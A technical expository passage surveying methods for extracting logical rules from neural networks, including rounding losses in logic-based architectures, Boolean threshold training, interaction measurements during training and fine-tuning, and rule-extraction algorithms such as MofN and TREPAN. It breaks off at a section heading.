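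- **Neural DNF networks** also have an AND layer and an OR layer, but consist of ordinary neurons. Perreault and colleagues credit Cingillioglu and Russo with the idea of constraining a neuron's bias so that it acts as AND or OR. If inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, the bias of an AND is the largest weight minus the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs. After training, a cut-off removes the small weights and the others all get the same size.
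- **Entropy-based logic explained networks** give each atom a relevance score. A penalty during training pushes most of the relevance onto a few atoms, and a cut-off removes the rest. The formula then lists the combinations of the remaining atoms for which the network answers yes.
- **Logic gate networks** have neurons with two inputs each. A neuron starts as a mixture of all 16 functions of two yes-or-no inputs. Training changes the proportions, and in the end each neuron keeps only the function with the largest share.

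### What rounding can lose

Rounding does little harm if training has brought the weights close to their rounded values. Otherwise, the formula can differ from the network even for a single node, as the constructed examples below show. In the second row, a total above 0 counts as yes. In the last two rows, an output above 0.5 counts as yes.

| Design | Before rounding | What it computes | Formula after rounding | Wrong cases |
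|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic explained network | relevance of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, with a cut-off of 0.25 | A AND B AND C | A AND B | 1 of 8 |
| Neural DNF network | AND node with weights 3, 1 and 1 | A AND (B OR C) | A, or A AND B AND C, depending on the cut-off | 1 or 2 of 8 |
| Neural Logic Network | AND node with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 | at least two of A, B and C | A AND B, for example | 2 of 8 |
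| Logic gate network | 40% AND, 30% OR, 30% XOR | A OR B | A AND B | 2 of 4 |

In the third row, one missing input reduces the output to 0.6, which still counts as yes, and two reduce it to 0.36, which does not. The node has therefore learned the two-of-three function, but setting each of its three weights to 0 or 1 always gets at least two cases wrong. In the last row, the inputs (1, 0) give 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 because OR and XOR both output yes, but the neuron keeps only AND, which outputs no.

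*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) traces part of the loss in neural DNF networks to nodes that combine several rules, like the one in the second row, and splits them into smaller nodes before rounding. The node in the second row would become (A AND B) and (A AND C), which the OR layer joins into exactly the original function. The two-of-three node would need three ANDs. Splitting makes the formula longer, and it can become impractical for nodes that count many inputs, such as the 10-of-20 threshold unit.

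The rounding algorithm of Perreault and colleagues also limits the damage from rounding by measuring the whole network's error after each change, so that later weights can compensate for earlier losses. But it measures error against the correct answers, not the answers the network gave before rounding. It may therefore remove mistakes that the soft network made, which raises accuracy and lowers fidelity. The lower fidelity matters only to someone who wants to know what gradient training had produced, since the formula still describes the rounded network.

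### Training with hard values from the start

Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, train networks without gradients or a separate rounding step. Every neuron in the finished network outputs 1 or −1, depending on the sign of its weighted sum. Training is a search for weights that satisfy two sets of constraints at once. Each neuron has a separate copy of its weights and inputs for every training example. One step of the algorithm adjusts each copy so that the neuron's output fits its inputs. The other step makes all copies of a weight equal and matches each neuron's output to the inputs of the neurons it feeds.

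To keep the formulas short, the training also requires the weighted sum to stay at least a certain distance from zero, called the margin. Suppose a neuron has m inputs, of which n can affect its output, and the squares of its weights add up to m. For some combination of inputs, flipping the relevant input with the smallest weight must change the sign of the sum. The flip changes the sum by twice that weight, so either before or after the flip, the sum is no further from zero than the weight. The margin therefore cannot exceed the smallest relevant weight, which is at most √(m/n). If the training requires a margin of √(m/σ), where the user chooses σ, then n is at most σ. The proof assumes that the neuron encounters every combination of its relevant inputs during training.

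With σ = 3, a neuron can only copy one input or compute the two-of-three function, apart from negations. The two-of-three function becomes AND if one input is a constant −1, and OR if one input is a constant 1.

Elser and Lal tested this on the multiplication table for the numbers 0 to 3, written in binary. A network with two hidden layers of four neurons, trained on all 16 products, learned a circuit of eight ANDs and one OR, with three negations. The circuit is correct but slightly longer than necessary, since an exhaustive search showed that eight gates are enough. One can check parts of it against arithmetic. For example, the last bit of the product is the AND of the last bits of the factors, so a product is odd only if both factors are odd.

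### How much data recovery requires

The multiplication table was complete, but training data are usually incomplete and fit many functions. There are 2^(32 × 2^32) functions with 32 binary inputs and 32 binary outputs. Elser and Lal's formula gives about 2^2,467 five-layer circuits of the kind that σ = 3 allows, many of which compute the same function. Learning from a few hundred examples is possible only because the circuits are restricted in this way.

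Elser and Lal generated data from random circuits of this type, in which about half of the gates only copied a value. With 128 training examples, accuracy on new inputs stayed well below 100 percent, so the learned circuits differed from the planted ones. With more than 256 examples, accuracy appeared to be approaching 100 percent when the runs stopped after a million steps. Elser and Lal estimate that slightly more than 128 examples contain enough information to determine the function, so the method needs perhaps twice the minimum. Gradient-trained networks showed no sign of reaching 100 percent with up to 512 examples, though Elser and Lal describe these networks as a baseline that others could improve.

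A network can reach nearly perfect accuracy with a circuit that differs from the planted one. The weights in the first layer were close to those of simple gates, but the weights in higher layers varied more. If two neurons always have the same value, a gate in the next layer can take its input from either one, or from a mixture of both, without changing the output.

Perreault and colleagues tested whether their method could recover the rules of Boolean networks. A Boolean network is a set of on-off variables, such as genes, with a formula for each variable that computes its next value from the current values. It is not a neural network. With 16 percent of the data, the method predicted over 97 percent of the values correctly in every case. With 40 percent of the data, its predictions were perfect and it recovered the true rules. The 97 percent accuracy alone would not have shown that the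 rules were correct.

They also trained networks to recognise from the final board of a game of tic-tac-toe whether X had won. The networks recovered the eight winning lines exactly. In a preliminary test, however, one network with perfect accuracy had learned the three rows and three columns, but for each diagonal it had learned that X wins if there is no O on it. This is correct for every finished game, the only kind of board in the data. O cannot have won, because any line of three Os would cross the diagonal, and the game cannot be a draw, because the board would then be full and the diagonal would hold three Xs. On an empty board, though, the rule wrongly implies that X has won.

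### When the restrictions are looser

The Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), an earlier system, uses similar AND and OR nodes, but its last layer adds their results with graded weights. Perreault and colleagues compared RRL with their own networks on tic-tac-toe and on Monk's second problem, a standard test with 432 examples. They reported F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that allows for classes of unequal size.

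| Task | System | F1 score | Rules learned, on average | Planted rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, 8 rules | Neural Logic Network | 100 | 8.0 | 100% |
| Tic-tac-toe, 8 rules | RRL | 100 | 313.6 | 75% |
| Monk's second problem, 15 rules | Neural Logic Network | 79.2 | 18.6 | 53% |
| Monk's second problem, 15 rules | RRL | 95.3 | 101.0 | 0% |

In the second task, the answer is yes if exactly two of six attributes have their first value. A DNF needs 15 rules of six conditions each to express this, one for each pair of attributes, while a layer that adds can count the attributes. RRL was the more accurate system but contained none of the planted rules, and it probably did something like this counting. A third task asked whether a balance tips to the left or right, which depends on comparing two products. A Neural Logic Network would have to list all 625 cases, and its F1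 score was 54 to 58, compared with 74 to 79 for RRL.

RRL also differs in its size and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the last layer. But it does show that a network with logical nodes can be highly accurate without containing the planted rules. The success of more restricted designs shows that training can find a rule when the architecture allows little else. This is weak evidence about ordinary networks, which can add up hundreds of partial clues instead, so rules extracted from them need separate tests.

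Adler and colleagues' experiments are more informative on this point, because their networks had no logical restrictions. The networks were also small, with one hidden layer and inputs whose meaning was known. When Adler and colleagues mixed the inputs before the hidden layer, the weights looked random, and the codes became visible only after they used the mixing matrix to undo the mixing. In deeper networks, each layer receives the mixed output of the previous one after a ReLU or similar step that cannot simply be reversed. Adler and colleagues propose to work through such networks layer by layer, but acknowledge that they do not yet have a method for the second and later layers.

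### Circuits compiled into networks

One can avoid the problem of recovery by learning the formula first. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, present an algorithm called MACCHIATO that does this in four steps:

1. It estimates which inputs have the most influence, meaning that flipping them most often changes whether the current circuit is wrong.
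2. It passes a small number of these inputs to ESPRESSO, a standard program for finding short DNFs, which returns a formula for the remaining errors.
3. It joins this formula to the circuit with XOR, which reverses the circuit's answer wherever the formula is true, and returns to the first step.
4. When the circuit is complete, it replaces each gate with a small group of ReLUs that computes the same function.

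Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the resulting network computes exactly the same function as the circuit, with no loss from rounding. Each group of neurons has a known role, so it is clear which part of the network corresponds to which part of the formula. But because the network was built from an existing circuit, it provides no evidence about what gradient training learns.

A second theorem bounds how far the circuit can be from the true function. The bound halves when the number of examples quadruples, but the theorem requires, among other things, that the errors remaining at each stage depend on at most log₂(B) of the B inputs, which is five for 32 inputs. At the first stage nothing has been learned yet, so the errors depend on the same inputs as the function itself. A formula with two four-variable clauses that share no variables already depends on eight inputs, so the theorem does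 not cover it. It also does not cover nearly all the formulas in the main experiments of Adler and colleagues. In Ghoukasian and Kratsios's tests, the compiled networks were more accurate than gradient-trained networks of the same size in several settings with little data, and less accurate in others.

The network matches the circuit exactly on inputs of 0 and 1. For example, ReLU(A + B) − 2 ReLU(A + B − 1) computes XOR correctly in all four binary cases. If A and B are both 0.5, it gives 1, the same output as when exactly one of them is 1, although the circuit doesn't define an output for such inputs.

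The match also depends on the compiled weights, and further training on new data may change any of them. If training changes the factor of 2 in the XOR gate to 1.4, for example, the output for A = B = 1 becomes 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. This counts as yes at a cut-off of 0.5, so the gate computes OR where the circuit has XOR. Smaller changes might leave every answer the same, but the proof would no longer cover the network, and the user would have to check the gates again or compile a new network.

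## Measurements of logical terms during training

The experiments with planted rules mostly examined networks after training. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University also follows networks during training, and it works with ordinary image classifiers and language models whose rules nobody knows in advance. The group hides parts of an input, records how the output changes, and expresses the changes as a sum of logical terms, rather than searching the weights for rules.

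### AND terms from masked inputs

An input has n variables, such as ten words of a sentence or ten patches of an image. The researchers mask a variable by replacing it with a neutral value, such as a special token that stands for a missing word. For a set T of variables, v(T) is the network's output when the variables in T stay visible and the others are masked. This output must be a single number, and in most of the experiments it is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer.

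The AND interaction of a set S is

I(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where |S| is the number of variables in S. For two variables this is v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅), the effect of the pair beyond the separate effects of its members. The economist John Harsanyi used the same quantity in 1963 to analyse bargaining. Suppose a network scores how positive a phrase is:

| Visible words | Output v | AND interaction |
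|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 |
| "not", "good" | −1.5 | −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3 |

The separate effects of the two words would add up to 1.5. The actual output is −1.5, so the AND term for the pair is −3.

The interactions of all subsets of T, including T itself, add up to v(T). In the example, −0.5 + 2 − 3 = −1.5. This works in general because, for any smaller set L inside T, the output v(L) appears once in the interaction of every set from L to T, inclusive. Half of these appearances have a plus sign and half have a minus sign, so they cancel and only v(T) is left.

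*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact match "universal matching" and lists it among four properties that make the explanation faithful. But the proof doesn't depend on any property of neural networks. It rewrites 2^n outputs as 2^n interactions, which works equally well for a table of random numbers or an untrained network. An exact match is therefore no evidence that a network uses logic. The group's empirical claim is that only a few of the terms are large in trained networks.

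### Different exact models of the same outputs

If we allow only AND terms, exactly one set of terms matches all the outputs, but it can contain more terms than necessary. For example, a network that computes A OR B outputs 0 when both inputs are masked and 1 otherwise. Its AND terms are 1 for A, 1 for B and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the pair. The negative term corrects for double counting when both inputs are visible. A single OR term of 1, which contributes whenever at least one of its variables is visible, matches the same four outputs.

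Both descriptions are exact, and so is any mixture of them, such as AND terms of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 with an OR term of 0.5. The group allows both kinds of term and divides each output into two parts:

v_and(T) = 0.5 v(T) + γ(T) and v_or(T) = 0.5 v(T) − γ(T)

The AND terms come from the first part, and the OR terms come from the second through a similar formula in which visible and masked variables swap roles. Each masked version of the input has a free number γ(T), and a search adjusts these numbers to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the terms. For A OR B, this sum is 3 with AND terms alone and 1 with the OR term, so minimizing it gives the OR term. The group still used this procedure in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026).

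The smallest sum does not always single out one answer. For the two-of-three neuron, no combination of terms has a sum below 5, but many reach it, including these:

| Terms | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|
| AND of each pair: +1; AND of all three: −2 | 5 |
| OR of each pair: +1; OR of all three: −2 | 5 |
| Each single input: +1; OR of all three: −1; AND of all three: −1 | 5 |

With two inputs visible, the first row gives 1, the second gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the third gives 2 − 1 = 1. The first row counts complete pairs, while the third counts inputs and makes two corrections. The rows also differ in the number of variables per term, which the group calls the order of an interaction. The first two rows contain terms of orders 2 and 3, and the third contains terms of orders 1 and 3. The outputs therefore don't fully determine the distribution of terms over orders, which the group tracks during training.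 Using only AND terms would avoid this problem but would make the descriptions longer.

Different networks can also have identical terms. The two XOR networks from the first section have different hidden neurons but the same outputs, so both get an OR term of 1 and an AND term of −1. Forcing a hidden neuron to 0 distinguishes the two networks, but masking inputs cannot. Zhang's group attributes the interactions to the network as a whole rather than to particular neurons, so the terms support claims about the network's outputs but not about its parts.

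### How few terms are enough

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) reports the number of large terms in 14 networks, from image classifiers to language models with about 14 billion weights. An input with ten variables has about 2,000 possible AND and OR terms. An average of 10 to 79 of them were large, depending on the network. The 100 largest terms explained 99.7 percent of the variation in the outputs on all masked versions of an input (R² = 0.997).

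A table of random numbers has no such short summary, so this is a finding about trained networks. It is less clear that it is a finding about logic. A network that added up ten independent pieces of evidence would have ten terms of order 1 and no conjunctions. A network that outputs yes when at least 5 of 10 inputs are on follows a simple rule but has 638 nonzero AND terms, some as large as 126. The number of terms therefore measures how well this vocabulary suits the network. R² also differs from fidelity as defined earlier, because a small error in the score can change a yes to a no if the score is near the cut-off.

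The group has also tried to prove that the terms must be few. The theorem in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) has three conditions:

- The network has no AND terms above a certain order.
- On average, the output rises as more variables become visible.
- The average output does not fall too quickly as variables are masked.

The number of terms larger than a threshold τ then grows at most like a power of n divided by τ, far more slowly than 2^n. Ren and colleagues put the exponent between 1.9 and 2.2, while a companion paper citing the same theorem gives a range of 0.9 to 1.2. For ten variables, the power of n is roughly 100 with the first range and roughly 10 with the second, before any constants.

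Much of the result depends on the first condition. An OR over ten variables satisfies the other two, if we allow the average to stay level, but it has 1,023 AND terms, each of magnitude 1. The first condition excludes this function by assuming that complex terms are absent, which is a large part of what the theorem is supposed to explain.

The 2026 overview by Zhang and colleagues replaces these conditions with the requirement that the average output rise smoothly as the number of visible variables increases. Averages alone can't limit the number of terms. If we add an AND term of +5 for 22 pairs of variables and −5 for 22 other pairs, every average stays the same, but the network has 44 more large terms. The overview therefore also uses a coefficient that measures how much positive and negative terms cancel. The coefficient was above 0.1 for more than 96 percent of the inputs to language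 models and about 87 percent of those to image classifiers. The group measured these values rather than deriving them, so the bound combines a proof with an observation about the tested networks. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* is cautious about the wider claim, stating that it is "still hard to say that the interaction is the ultimate explanation".

### What masking measures

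The terms describe one input and its masked versions. Terms for one film review do not predict the network's answer to another, so each input needs its own logical model. With ten variables, 1,023 of the 1,024 versions have at least one variable masked, and a network trained on complete images or sentences may respond to them in ways that have little to do with its normal behaviour.

The value that replaces a masked input also affects the terms. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If masking sets an input to 0, the only nonzero term is the AND of the pair. If masking sets it to 0.5, perhaps because that is its average in the data, the output is 0.25 when both inputs are masked, 0.5 when one is masked, and 1 when neither is masked.

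| Masked value | Constant v(∅) | Each input alone | AND of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both rows describe the same network, but it looks like a pure AND only in the first. Ren and colleagues used a mask token as the replacement value for text and the centre of a cluster of points for three-dimensional shapes. For images, they masked regions of a hidden layer by setting them to 0, so the atoms of these logical models are not literally patches of the picture. They did not compare replacement values on the same network, a test that would show how much their findings depend on the choice.

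A third restriction is computing time, because each additional variable doubles the number of masked versions. Ren and colleagues report 35 to 40 seconds per input with ten variables, so at the same rate 20 variables would take about ten hours. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which examines prompts for language models, therefore analyses only a selection of the words. The rest of the prompt stays fixed, so the terms omit any interaction that involves masking it. Approximation methods exist for larger inputs, but the exact match holds only if the network is run on every masked version.

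### Two phases of training

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) computed the terms repeatedly during training. They used six datasets: handwritten digits, two collections of small photographs, pictures of bird species, sentences from film reviews, and three-dimensional shapes. The networks included several standard image classifiers, two small versions of the language network BERT, and a network for 3D points. Ren and colleagues repeated the measurements on most of these combinations of network and dataset, averaging over 50 test inputs for each network. They counted a term as large if its size was at least 3 percent of the average difference between the network's outputs on fully visible and fully masked inputs.

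The same pattern appeared in every case:

1. Before training, most of the total strength was in terms of medium order, with about half of the variables.
2. In the first phase, terms of medium and high order shrank until almost only low-order terms were left.
3. In the second phase, terms of gradually increasing order appeared.

The starting pattern probably arises because medium-sized groups of variables are the most numerous. Ten variables form 252 groups of five but only 10 groups of one and 1 group of ten. If random weights give every group a random interaction of similar size, the medium orders therefore have the largest total. The companion paper by Zhang and colleagues proves this under the assumption that all the interactions follow the same normal distribution. If the outputs are random instead, higher-order terms are larger on average because each adds up more outputs. The peak then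 moves from order 5 to order 6, but the overall shape is similar.

The later changes are more informative because counting alone does not produce them. A network learning to recognise digits or birds could have built complex combinations from the beginning.

### The link to overfitting

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not help with new ones. The usual sign is a growing gap between training error and test error. In all the networks examined in the companion paper, the gap began to grow at about the time higher-order terms started to appear. However, Zhang and colleagues defined the end of the first phase as the moment when the gap starts to grow, so part of this agreement follows from the definition. They did find that most networks had almost exclusively low-order terms just before that moment. Defining the boundary by the terms alone would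 have made the comparison more convincing.

They offer two further pieces of evidence. First, low-order terms were more similar between training and test inputs of the same category than high-order terms were. Second, they trained networks on digits and photographs with some examples falsely labelled, and the networks used terms of much higher order for the mislabelled examples than for the others. This is plausible because a network can only fit a false label by treating that input differently from similar ones. But the mislabelled examples were the ones an earlier network had been least confident about, so they were already unusual, which could also explain the higher-order terms. Mislabelling randomly chosen examples would separate the two explanations.

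Ren and colleagues assigned random labels to 1 percent of the digits, 1 percent of one photograph collection and 5 percent of the bird pictures to make overfitting more visible. The second phase in those experiments is therefore partly a response to the added errors. It also appeared with film reviews and 3D shapes, where they added no errors.

In the 2026 overview, Zhang and colleagues test generalisation by training a second network of the same design directly on the test data. They count a term in the first network as generalisable if it is also large in the second. More than 70 percent of the strength of first-order terms comes from generalisable terms, compared with about 33 percent for order 6. Some of this difference could arise by chance. If each network had 5 large terms chosen at random, on average half would match among the 10 possible terms of order 1, but about 2 percent would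 match among the 210 of order 6. Zhang and colleagues would need to compare their percentages with such chance levels to show how much less general the complex terms are.

Some high-order terms are useful. According to the companion paper, test accuracy continues to improve in the second phase, as useful and overfitted terms appear together. Ren and colleagues suggest tracking the order of the terms for each training example and treating a rise in high-order terms as a sign of overfitting. This could show which examples are overfitted, whereas the usual gap between training and test error shows only that overfitting has begun somewhere. Developers could then remove the overfitted examples, or stop training early on a few difficult ones.

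### A formula for the second phase

Ren and colleagues explain the second phase by treating training as a regression problem. They take the terms of the fully trained network as the target and assume that random noise in the weights disturbs the learning of each term. The variance of the noise is 2^k σ² for a term of order k, because such a term adds up 2^k outputs, each with its own noise. They also assume that σ² falls as training proceeds.

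The full solution involves all the terms at once, but a single term by itself shows how it works. Its variables are all visible in a fraction 1/2^k of the masked versions. Minimising the expected squared error gives a learned size of

final size / (1 + 4^k σ²)

The next table lists the learned share of the final size.

| Order | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 96% | 100% |
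| 3 | 14% | 61% | 99% |
| 5 | 1% | 9% | 91% |

When there is a lot of noise, only simple terms are worth learning. More complex ones follow as the noise decreases. Ren and colleagues prove that the full solution has the same tendency and find that this solution matches the measured distribution over the orders well at different stages of training.

Ren and colleagues call this a prediction, but it requires knowing the terms in the finished network and σ², and neither is known in advance. They chose σ² separately at each stage to give the best match, and they acknowledge that its relation to the course of training is unclear. The formula therefore interpolates between a simple beginning and a known end, using one adjustable number per stage. The match is good even with so few adjustable numbers, which is some evidence for the formula. But the order in which terms appear follows from the assumptions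 that noise falls and that it affects complex terms more, and they derive neither from the training algorithm. They describe the first phase, which has even less support, as the removal of random initial terms while the network approaches the solution for high noise.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect a theory of training to describe coarse statistics instead of individual weights, as the distribution over orders does. But they also want its interim assumptions to be derived eventually from the training process, and its quantitative predictions to be tested by experiment. They expect such a theory to succeed, whereas Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity of learning is irreducible.

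### Fine-tuning language models

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, then often train it further on a smaller set of prompts with example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the logical terms during this second stage. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with between 3 and 8 billion weights, using data on emotions, law and general instructions. The variables were words in the prompt, and the output was the log-odds of the target answer, summed over its tokens. In one of their examples, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" form an AND term that adds 0.41 to the log-odds of "acceleration".

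In their fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues sorted the terms at each step into three groups. Terms that were present from the start and stayed were mostly of low order, and they mostly raised the score of the target answer. Terms that disappeared were more complex, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled. Most of the terms that appeared during fine-tuning resembled the ones that had disappeared. The useful removal happened very early, for instance within the first 1,000 steps. After that, training mainly added complex terms, and the gap between training and test error grew along with them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly removes noise and rarely adds reliable patterns, and that developers should stop it early.

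These gains and losses come from measurements, unlike the sentences in the account of training as belief change. But sorting the terms into lasting and changing ones may contribute to the result. If a term counts as present when its size exceeds a cut-off, as in the group's earlier work, then a small term near the cut-off can vanish and reappear with slight changes in the weights, while a term that stays above the cut-off throughout is likely to be large. The lasting terms would then probably look reliable and the changing ones would look like noise, even if fine-tuning did nothing systematic. Reporting how much each term changed, without a cut-off, would help to rule this out.

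The test for reliability has a similar problem. It counts a term as generalisable if a language model with a different architecture also has it, with the same sign. But two models can share an error, for example because both learned it from the same websites. And if the second model has not had the same fine-tuning, it will lack the terms that fine-tuning is meant to teach, such as a convention for labelling emotions, and the test will classify those terms as noise.

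The 2026 overview by Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model built on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Given the same prompts, the models in each pair shared many terms, particularly terms of orders 1 and 2. This suggests that the terms partly reflect the task and the language, not only chance effects of one training run.

### Functions that training can learn step by step

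Other theoretical work starts from the function to be learned and examines whether gradient training can find it. In *The merged-staircase property* (2022), Abbe and colleagues study two-layer networks with a very large number of inputs, only a few of which affect the function's output. They use each training example once and let the amount of training grow only in proportion to the number of inputs.

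Each input is either 1 or −1. Any numerical function of such inputs, including any yes-or-no function, is a weighted sum of products such as x1, x1x2 or x1x2x3. The function has the merged-staircase property if one can order its products so that each contains at most one input that has not appeared before. Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for learning under these conditions.

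Their result separates two functions that look equally complex, since both depend on the same three inputs and contain the same product of order 3:

- x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 has the property, because each product adds one new input.
- x1x2x3 alone does not have it, because all three inputs are new at once.

The two functions differ in which correlations the network can use at the start of training. For the first function, the correct answer is correlated with x1, so the gradient strengthens the weights from x1. The answer is not correlated with x2 overall, but once the network responds to x1, it can pick up the correlation with x2 among examples with x1 = 1, where the function is 1 + x2 + x2x3. Once it also responds to x2, it can pick up the correlation with x3 among examples with x1 = x2 = 1, where the function is 2 + x3. For the product alone, the answer is uncorrelated with any single input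 or pair of inputs, so the gradient contains almost no information about which three inputs matter.

Of the small formulas used earlier, AND and the two-of-three function have this property. With 1 for true and −1 for false, A AND B is (−1 + A + B + AB) / 2, and the two-of-three function is (A + B + C − ABC) / 2. XOR is −AB, which does not have the property because it introduces two inputs at once. XOR is easy to train when a network has only two inputs, but finding the right two among thousands is much harder if neither one alone helps predict the output.

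Abbe and colleagues' result agrees with the two-phase experiments that simple parts come first, but in their result, whether a network learns a complex term within the permitted time also depends on the simpler terms. In Ren and colleagues' formula, a term of order 3 in the finished network contributes the same amount at a given noise level whether or not simpler terms accompany it. An experiment could compare the two accounts by training networks on both functions and measuring when the product of order 3 appears.

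The comparison would need care, because "order" means different things in the two theories. If masking changes an input from 1 to −1, the function x1x2x3 has seven AND terms at the input (1, 1, 1): 2 for each single input, −4 for each pair and 8 for all three. No single input is correlated with the answer, so single inputs give training no initial signal, but the first-order terms might lead someone to expect training to pick them up early. If masking instead sets an input to 0 and the network still multiplies its inputs, only the AND of all three remains.

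## Rules extracted from ordinary trained networks and how well they match

The AND and OR terms that Zhang's group measures describe one input and its masked versions, whereas rule extraction is usually meant to produce a single set of rules that covers all inputs. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* lists 81 methods from 89 papers, the oldest from 1988, and all but three of the methods describe the network as a whole. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) count 132 methods, including some for other kinds of opaque classifier.

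Decompositional methods extract rules for each neuron from its weights, then combine them into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its outputs. Pedagogical methods run the network on many inputs and fit rules to its outputs without looking at the weights. Only decompositional methods can support claims about the network's parts, because pedagogical methods examine only its outputs. But pedagogical methods work for networks of any design, while most of the decompositional methods in the review were made for networks with at most three hidden layers.

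### Reading rules from the weights

A threshold unit with inputs A, B, C and D might have weights of 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and −0.2, and a threshold of 3.5. The weights of any two of A, B and C add up to at least 3.9, and D can reduce this only to 3.7. One of them alone gives at most 2.1. The rule "at least two of A, B and C" therefore matches the unit on all 16 inputs, although it leaves out D.

If the weight on D is changed to −0.7, two of the other inputs give only 3.2 to 3.4 when D is on, so the unit stays off. The rule is now wrong on 3 of the 16 input combinations, and its fidelity is 81 percent. An exact rule is "at least three of A, B, C and NOT D".

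Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compare two ways of finding such rules. Their SUBSET algorithm, a version of the standard method of the time, looks for sets of positively weighted inputs that together exceed the threshold. It then checks which negatively weighted inputs could cancel each set. For the unit with −0.7 this gives four rules:

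- A AND B AND NOT D
- A AND C AND NOT D
- B AND C AND NOT D
- A AND B AND C

The number of possible sets doubles with every additional input, so Towell and Shavlik had to cap the number of rules per neuron. SUBSET still produced about 300 rules for each of two molecular biology problems. A list like this also hides that A, B and C are interchangeable.

Their second algorithm, MofN, searches directly for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". It has six steps:

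1. Group the connections into each neuron by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that don't affect whether the neuron is active.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write each neuron as a rule with weighted conditions.
6. Simplify the rules, dropping weights and thresholds where possible.

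In the example, A, B and C form one group with an average weight of 2.0, and D forms another. In the third step, the algorithm first adds the weights of two active inputs from the first group, which gives 4.0. If D has a weight of −0.2, the total falls to 3.8, which is still above 3.5, so the algorithm can safely remove D. If D has a weight of −0.7, the total falls to 3.3, so the algorithm keeps D at this check.

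In a second check, the algorithm sets each group's contribution to zero and removes the group if this doesn't switch the neuron on or off for any training example. If no training example combines D with exactly two of A, B and C, the algorithm removes D even when its weight is −0.7. The resulting rule, "at least two of A, B and C", is correct for every training example but wrong for the three inputs missing from the training data.

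Grouping does keep MofN from discarding inputs one by one when their combined effect matters. If the unit had four inputs with a weight of −0.2 each, none of them could turn it off alone, but together they would lower 4.0 to 3.2. Towell and Shavlik attribute most differences between rules and networks to the combined effect of many small weights that the rules omit. They add that in a reasonably complex network, only an exact copy of a neuron and its connections would limit these differences.

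The fourth step can move the rules further from the network, because it retrains the thresholds on the correct answers. This suited Towell and Shavlik, who wanted to improve the handwritten rules that KBANN had turned into the network's starting weights. On the two molecular biology problems, the extracted rules had nearly the same accuracy as the networks and did better than rules from methods that revise symbolic rules directly. The extracted rules were therefore good classifiers, but similar accuracy does not establish their fidelity to the networks.

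MofN also relies on the starting rules for its labels. It assumes that training leaves each neuron's meaning roughly unchanged, and that each neuron is almost fully on or off. A network that starts from random weights has no labels for its hidden neurons, and a single neuron may not correspond to a concept. In Adler and colleagues' network, for example, neuron 4 belonged to the codes for four different clauses, so even an exact rule for that neuron would not describe any of the clauses.

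### Querying the network

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN avoids these assumptions by using only the network's answers. It builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from the first test to a final answer amounts to a rule. The tests can have the same "at least M of N" form as MofN's rules, but their conditions refer to the network's inputs. TREPAN works as follows:

1. It runs the network on the training examples and replaces the correct answers with the network's answers.
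2. It picks the end of the branch where further growth would improve fidelity most, considering how many inputs arrive there and how often the tree disagrees with the network about them.
3. If too few examples arrive there, it generates more inputs that satisfy the tests along the branch, and runs the network on them.
4. It chooses the test that best separates the inputs with different answers, starting from a single condition and adding others if they help.
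5. It repeats this until the inputs at each end almost certainly have the same answer, or the tree reaches a size limit.

An ordinary decision tree runs out of data as it grows, because each test divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating as many labelled examples as it needs, which also helps with gaps in the training data. It draws each input value separately, according to how often that value occurs in the data. Suppose the data for the four-weight unit include some examples with D on, but none that combine D with exactly two of A, B and C. TREPAN will eventually generate these combinations, and the unit's outputs will then reveal the effect of D. If D is off in all the training data, however, it is also off in all the generated inputs, so the tree cannot include it.

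*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* describes querying as the best option for deep networks because it works regardless of how the network was designed or trained, but notes that the result is only an approximation.

### Equal fidelity, different mistakes

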